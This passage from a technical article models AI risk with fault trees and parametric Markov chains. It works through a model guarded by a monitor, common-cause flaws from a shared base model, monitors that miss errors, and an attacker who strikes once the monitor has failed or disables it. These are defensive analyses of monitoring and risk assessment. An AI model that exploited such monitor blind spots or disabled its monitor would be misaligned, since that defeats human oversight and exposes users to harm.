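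Fault trees for automated driving have so far relied on better-known failure rates. The trees of Ghadhab and colleagues include failures of the computing hardware and its connections, but no event for perception software misreading a scene while the hardware works. The strictest level of the car industry's safety standard allows at most 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. Ghadhab and colleagues caution that their ranking of designs holds only for the rates they assumed, and they name parametric Markov models as future work for studying this sensitivity. A tree that included perception errors would need such an analysis even more, because the rates of those errors are less well known.

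### Rates that change during use

An AI component can have a constant failure rate even when some inputs are harder than others, as long as requests arrive independently from a fixed mix. The rate is then the average probability of failure per request times the number of requests per hour. The assumption of a constant rate fails when the mix or the model changes.

Williams and colleagues found that extremist content became about 18 times as frequent from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, although the GPT-5 rate, 0.1 per 100,000, is so low that part of the increase may be chance. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the frequency varied more within the life of one model than between successive models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so changes in users' requests can't explain all of this variation.

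A wider interval can represent such changes only if the method lets the rate vary over time within the interval. Suppose the model in the two-rate example starts with a = 0.1, and an update halfway through the period raises a to 1.8, with m = 0.1 throughout. The probability of harm by t = 1 is then 4.0 per cent, whereas no constant error rate gives more than 2.9 per cent. The changing rate is worse because the low rate keeps the model in service while the monitor has time to fail, and the high rate then makes an error likely.

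Parameterised uniformisation covers this result because it allows the rates to change at every tick, whereas sampling constant values of a would never reveal it, however wide the distribution. For a between 0.1 and 1.8, the method's upper bound is 5.0 per cent, which an analyst who expects updates should use. If the date of an update is known, the analyst can instead solve the chain up to that date and continue from the resulting state probabilities with the new rate.

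### Failures that need a different tree

The tree leaves out some causes of failure, such as deliberate triggers. An attacker chooses when to act and can repeat an input that works. If the attacker can see when the monitor has failed and can then cause an error at once, the probability of harm by t = 1 equals the probability that the monitor has failed by then, which is 9.5 per cent for m = 0.1. With random errors at a = 1, the probability of harm is 2.6 per cent.

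An interval for a from zero to very high values would cover this case, but it would no longer describe anything an analyst could measure by counting errors. Modeling the attack as a choice without a probability is clearer and leads to a Markov automaton. If the attacker can also disable the monitor, the tree needs a separate event for this new route to harm.

Sharing a model between a component and its monitor is more dangerous when failures are rare. If both are built on the same model, one flaw may cause an error and also keep the monitor from detecting it. Suppose the failure rates a and m are both 0.0001 and the failures are independent. The probability of harm by t = 1 is 5 × 10⁻⁹. If a shared flaw also causes both failures together at a rate of 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of either rate, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁶, or 200 times higher.

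To get this result without changing the tree, the analyst would have to multiply both a and m by 14, and the answer would still be wrong for other deadlines. Over ten periods, harm from the shared flaw becomes ten times as likely, but harm from two independent failures becomes a hundred times as likely. The tree needs a basic event for the shared flaw, joined to the priority-AND gate by an OR gate. If the flaw instead triggered both inputs of the priority-AND gate, the analyst would have to decide which failure comes first, and published definitions disagree on this. Sampling the two rates together, as for the state-of-knowledge correlation, does not replace the basic event, because it links the rates and not the failures.

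Finally, a monitor can miss an error without having failed. A model that checks another model's output will overlook some errors on an ordinary day, and the two-rate example has no place for this. If the working monitor misses each error with probability p, the chain needs a transition from "all working" to "harm" at rate pa, and the rate of caught errors falls to (1 − p)a. The eventual probability of harm becomes

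(m + pa)/(a + m).

With a = 1, m = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the extra term raises the eventual probability of harm from 9.1 to 13.6 per cent. As the model becomes more error-prone and a increases, this probability approaches zero without the term but never falls below 5 per cent with it. The estimate of p depends on the number of errors shown to the monitor, not on its hours in service. If the monitor catches all 100 errors in a test, p could still be as high as 3 per cent.

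## A worked case with rates that span orders of magnitude

Adding a shared flaw to the two-rate example, as in the previous section, gives a tree with three unknown rates. Harm occurs if the monitor fails before the model errs, or if the flaw makes both fail at once. An OR gate joins this common cause, which occurs at rate c, to the priority-AND gate.

The ranges below are an illustration and describe no actual product. The rarest event has the widest range.

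| Rate per period | Lowest | Geometric midpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors, a | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Monitor failures, m | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Common cause, c | 0.00001 | 0.00032 | 0.01 |

The geometric midpoint is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale.

The common cause strikes independently of the other two events, so the probability of escaping harm is the product of the probabilities of escaping it on each route. This gives

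P(t) = 1 − e^(−ct) · (1 − P₂(t)),

where P₂(t) is the deadline formula for the two-rate example. The deadline is the end of the first period, t = 1.

### Why two corners give the whole range

The probability of harm is 0.000015 when all three rates are at their lowest and 0.035, about 2,400 times as high, when all three are at their highest. A company that runs 1,000 copies could expect one case of harm every 67 periods at the lowest rates and 35 cases per period at the highest.

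Two calculations are enough to find this range because the probability rises with every rate throughout the region. This is clear for m and c, since losing the monitor or adding common causes never prevents harm. The rise with a needs justification, because in the two-rate example the probability peaks at a = 1.8 and then falls.

P₂ adds up contributions from every moment u before the deadline, each the density of a first error at u, a·e^(−au), times the probability that the monitor has failed by then. Only the density depends on a, and its derivative in a is (1 − au)e^(−au), which is nonnegative when au is at most 1. Here neither a nor u exceeds 1, so raising a never lowers any contribution. In general, the corners suffice whenever the highest error rate times the deadline is at most 1. With a deadline of ten periods this argument would fail, and the analyst would again have to search for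 an interior maximum.

Programs can search for such arguments. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (Spel, Junges and Katoen, 2019) presents an algorithm that uses a chain's structure to order its states by their probability of reaching a target, here harm. The algorithm then checks, state by state, whether raising a parameter shifts probability towards the more dangerous states. It returns "increasing", "decreasing" or "unknown".

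For the rate a, such a check would return "unknown" even in this region, as it would for the repaired monitor. Some unknown results are unavoidable because, as Spel and colleagues prove, deciding monotonicity exactly is at least as hard as verifying a region. Disproving monotonicity is often easy, since three points on a line can be enough, such as a = 1, 1.8 and 10 in the two-rate example.

### Which rate matters most

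At the geometric midpoints, the probability of harm is 0.00078. The ordered path, in which the monitor fails and then the model errs, contributes 60 per cent of it, and the common cause contributes the rest. The elasticities are the percentage changes in this probability for a one per cent change in each rate. They are 0.59 for m, 0.56 for a and 0.40 for c, so an analyst who relied on them would test the common cause last.

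But an error of one per cent is not a concern here. In the next table, each rate varies over its full range while the other two stay at their midpoints.

| Rate moved | Harm at its lowest value | Harm at its highest value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00037 | 0.0029 | 8 |
| m | 0.00036 | 0.0048 | 13 |
| c | 0.00048 | 0.0104 | 22 |

The common cause now ranks first because its rate is uncertain over three orders of magnitude instead of two, even though it has the smallest effect per percentage point.

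This ranking depends on the values of the other rates. At a = 1, moving m over its range changes the result 45-fold, while moving c over its range changes it only about fivefold. The ranking also depends on what it is used for. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks AI-enabled attacks into steps, estimates a probability for each, and suggests focusing test effort on the parameter whose uncertainty most affects the upper bound of the risk. In the three-rate case, the upper bound is 0.035. Lowering one rate alone from its highest value to its midpoint reduces the bound to 0.013 for m, 0.014 for a, and 0.026 for c, so the monitor ranks first and the common cause last.

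A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), ranks risk factors without choosing a reference point. It uses Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how far the whole distribution of the result would shift, on average, if the analyst learned one factor's exact value. This requires a probability distribution for every factor.

### A target of one in a thousand

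A target makes it easier to choose between these rankings. Suppose the probability of harm in one period must stay below 0.001. The common cause produces harm by itself with a probability of almost exactly c, so c must be below 0.001 whatever a and m are. The rates a and m can compensate for each other, because the ordered path depends roughly on their product. The fixed limit on c is a good reason to test the common cause first, even though the monitor dominates the worst case.

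Suppose next that c is 0.0001 and a is 0.1. The ordered path can then contribute at most the remaining 0.0009, so m must be below about 0.019. The small-rate approximation, am/2, gives a slightly stricter limit of 0.018.

By the rule of three, a monitor has to run for about 155 failure-free periods to show at 95 per cent confidence that m meets the exact limit, or about 170 for the stricter limit. Showing that c is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 periods without a common-cause failure. If a period is 1,000 hours, that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 copies running non-stop for a year.

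The difference comes from redundancy. The ordered path needs two failures, so modest evidence about each supports a strong conclusion about both happening. Without the tree, showing that this path causes harm with a probability below 0.0009 would take about 3,300 one-period trials. The common cause needs only one event, so the tree does not reduce the number of trials needed for it.

Still, 30,000 periods is more than the target requires, because the limit of 0.0001 for c was only one way of dividing up the 0.001. Suppose the complete system runs for T periods with neither a monitor failure nor a common-cause failure. The rule of three then applies to the sum of the two rates, so m + c is at most 3/T at 95 per cent confidence. The bound on the hump in the two-rate example means that the probability of harm can't exceed c + 0.30m, however often the model errs. Since c + 0.30m is no more than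 m + c, the probability of harm is below 0.001 at the same confidence after 3,000 periods without either failure.

This plan needs a tenth of the exposure and no estimate of a, but it requires regular tests of the monitor, whose failures are silent. If one failure of either kind occurs, the required exposure rises to about 4,700 periods.

### Comparing designs

An engineer often needs to know which of two designs is safer, and the answer can be much more certain than either design's probability of harm. For example, the probability of harm along the ordered path grows by a factor of about 5,000 between the lowest and highest values of a and m. But repairing the monitor at a rate of 10 per period divides that probability by between 4.8 and 5.5 at all four combinations of those extreme values. The uncertainty about a and m affects both designs in the same way and almost cancels in the ratio.

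The benefit of repair to the whole system is less certain, because repair does not affect the common cause. At the midpoints, repair lowers the total from 0.00078 to 0.00040, but if c is 0.01, the total falls by only 4 per cent. Repair never does harm in this tree, but whether it is worth the money depends on c.

In other comparisons, the better option depends on the parameter values. Suppose a monitor built on a different base model cuts c to a tenth but fails twice as often. At the midpoints, this makes the system slightly worse, with a probability of harm of 0.00096. If c is 0.01, it makes the system about five times safer. The new monitor is better when c exceeds roughly half the product of a and m. The ranges are too wide to settle the choice, but tests can address whether c exceeds that threshold.

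In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues make a similar point about whole models. They note that two risk models may disagree widely about expected annual damage and still rank three interventions in the same order, and they argue that for many decisions this agreement may matter more than absolute accuracy. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share assumptions. Two trees that both leave out the common cause would agree, possibly wrongly, that repair is the best investment.

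### What each method costs

For a tree this small, computation time is no reason to prefer one method over another. The formula fits on one line, two evaluations give the exact range, and a thousand random draws take a fraction of a second.

Parameterised uniformisation also does well here. Without any splitting, it gives bounds of 0.000014 and 0.045, and the upper bound is only 27 per cent above the true maximum for constant rates.

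Larger trees separate the methods:

| Method | Three-rate case | Realistic trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | One line | Up to 20 basic events and three unknown rates, with no deadline |
| Two corners | Two runs | Two runs for any number of rates, if the direction of each is known |
| Bounds with splitting | Useful bounds without a split | Cost grows exponentially with the number of rates |
| Sampling | Under a second | 100 draws in 75 seconds for 21 unknown rates |

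The limits on formulas come from Volk and colleagues, and the sampling time comes from Badings and colleagues, who report it for a railway-crossing tree with 8,401 states. Computing the band around the results took only another six seconds.

A time limit makes formulas harder to derive, but it helps with repeated numerical runs. To find the unreliability at a given time, a program can solve independent modules separately and combine the results, which it can't do for the MTTF. Volk and colleagues timed one version of HECS, the textbook computer system, at 30.3 seconds with no simplifications and 0.04 seconds with all of them. At those speeds, 1,000 draws of the failure rates would take more than eight hours without the simplifications and 40 seconds with them.

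Evaluating corners takes so little computation that it is worth some effort to establish first whether the result rises or falls with each rate. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) helps by merging states that have the same probability as each other of reaching the target, whatever the parameter values. The merged chain gives the same answers, and in the paper's experiments it sped up both monotonicity checks and parameter lifting. The size of the reduction varied from model to model.

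In practice, obtaining a model's parameters usually takes more effort than the computation. Murray and colleagues report that eliciting the parameters of one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Observing three thousand failure-free periods may take far more effort than that.

### The objection from false precision

A figure such as 0.00078 comes from the midpoints of three guesses, although it looks like a measurement. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical of detailed models for this reason. They warned that where evidence is sparse, more detail may give a "false sense of accuracy" and make the results overly sensitive to weak assumptions.

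Adding probability distributions doesn't remove the problem, because the results then depend on assumptions that aren't based on evidence about the system. If all three rates are independent and log-uniform over their ranges, the probability that the system misses the target of 0.001 is about 60 per cent. If they are uniform on the ordinary scale, it is over 99 per cent. The mean probability of harm under the log-uniform distributions is 0.0031, four times the value at the midpoints. If one unknown determines both a and m, the mean rises to 0.0049.

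The independence assumption becomes harder to defend as trees grow. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. They also think the evidence rarely justifies assuming independence, as most current AI risk models do.

One reply is that analysts should show all of this uncertainty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends the upper levels of a scale that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996. The scale starts with noting a hazard, continues through worst cases and best estimates, and ends with displaying the uncertainty in the risk. In the three-rate case, the worst case is 0.035 and the best estimate is 0.00078. A reader who sees only one of these numbers will misjudge how much the analyst knows.

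A better reply is to draw weaker conclusions from the model. Jackson and colleagues note that enforcing a threshold may need conservative upper bounds, while choosing among mitigations may need only the direction of an effect. The upper bound of 0.035 is enough to refuse a claim that the system meets the target, and the ratio of about five is enough to recommend repair if repair is cheap. The condition that c must be below 0.001 does not depend on any rate estimate. The objection rules out quoting 0.00078 as the system's risk, but it does little to weaken conclusions that hold throughout the region.

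### The objection that the tree is wrong

Wide ranges allow for errors in the rates, but they do not compensate for a gate missing from the tree. The tree assumes that a working monitor catches every error. If it misses 5 per cent of them, as in the previous section, the probability of harm at the midpoints rises about sevenfold, from 0.00078 to 0.0055. This effect is almost as large as that of varying a over its full hundredfold range.

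Mistakes of this kind vary greatly in importance. The OR gate also lets the common cause do harm after a caught error has taken the model out of service. Correcting this lowers the worst case only from 0.035 to 0.032.

Some risk models include a "leak" term for unlisted routes to harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. In the three-rate case, a leak would enter the formula exactly as c does. To meet a target of 0.001, all the causes the analyst hasn't thought of must therefore contribute less than 0.001 per period in total, and testing the listed components can't show that they do.

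The workshop participants suggested that many current methods give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the scenarios. Exceeding a risk target is therefore more informative than meeting it. Adding a route through an OR gate can only raise the probability of harm, so if the listed routes already put that probability above the target, a more complete tree would too. If they keep it below the target, the omitted routes could still raise it above.

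Once someone names a missing route, the model can be used to work out what to test. With a = 0.1, if the monitor missed more than about 1 per cent of errors, those misses alone would break the target. Showing that the monitor does better takes about 300 known errors, all of them caught. This test takes little effort compared with 3,000 periods of operation, so it should come first.

### The objection that analysts choose ranges to please

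Nobody has measured the common-cause rate c. It came first in the full-range ranking because the analyst gave it a range spanning a factor of 1,000. With a hundredfold range around the same midpoint, as for the other two rates, moving c across its range would have changed the result only about sevenfold, and c would have ranked last.

A developer could use this freedom to turn a clear failure into a pass. Cutting the highest values of a and m to a tenth, and that of c to a twentieth, lowers the worst case to 0.00097, which meets the target. Each change might look reasonable in a report.

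*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes two further choices of this kind. An assessor can be deliberately pessimistic by using an upper confidence bound instead of a central estimate. The assessor also chooses how to define the event, and harm in one interaction is much less likely than harm in any interaction during a year. In the three-rate case, a developer can truthfully quote either a probability of 0.00078 for one copy or the corresponding 54 per cent chance of at least one case of harm among 1,000 copies.

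Honest experts can also supply ranges that are too narrow. The cyber-risk study that uses Borgonovo's index compared human experts with language models prompted to act as experts. For one ransomware scenario, the humans' results became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI capabilities moved beyond anything yet observed, but the language models' results did not. An analyst who takes ranges from a language model may therefore get similar widths for familiar and unprecedented events.

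To limit the damage, Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them and the level of confidence, and revising the assumptions when the evidence changes. They also warn against letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit its model. For a fault tree, the analyst should fix the ranges before computing any result, then report which conclusions change if a range becomes ten times wider.

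The most reliable protection is to base the decision on conditions that don't depend on the ranges. A developer who narrows the stated range for c still has to show that c is below 0.001, which takes about 3,000 periods without a common-cause failure.
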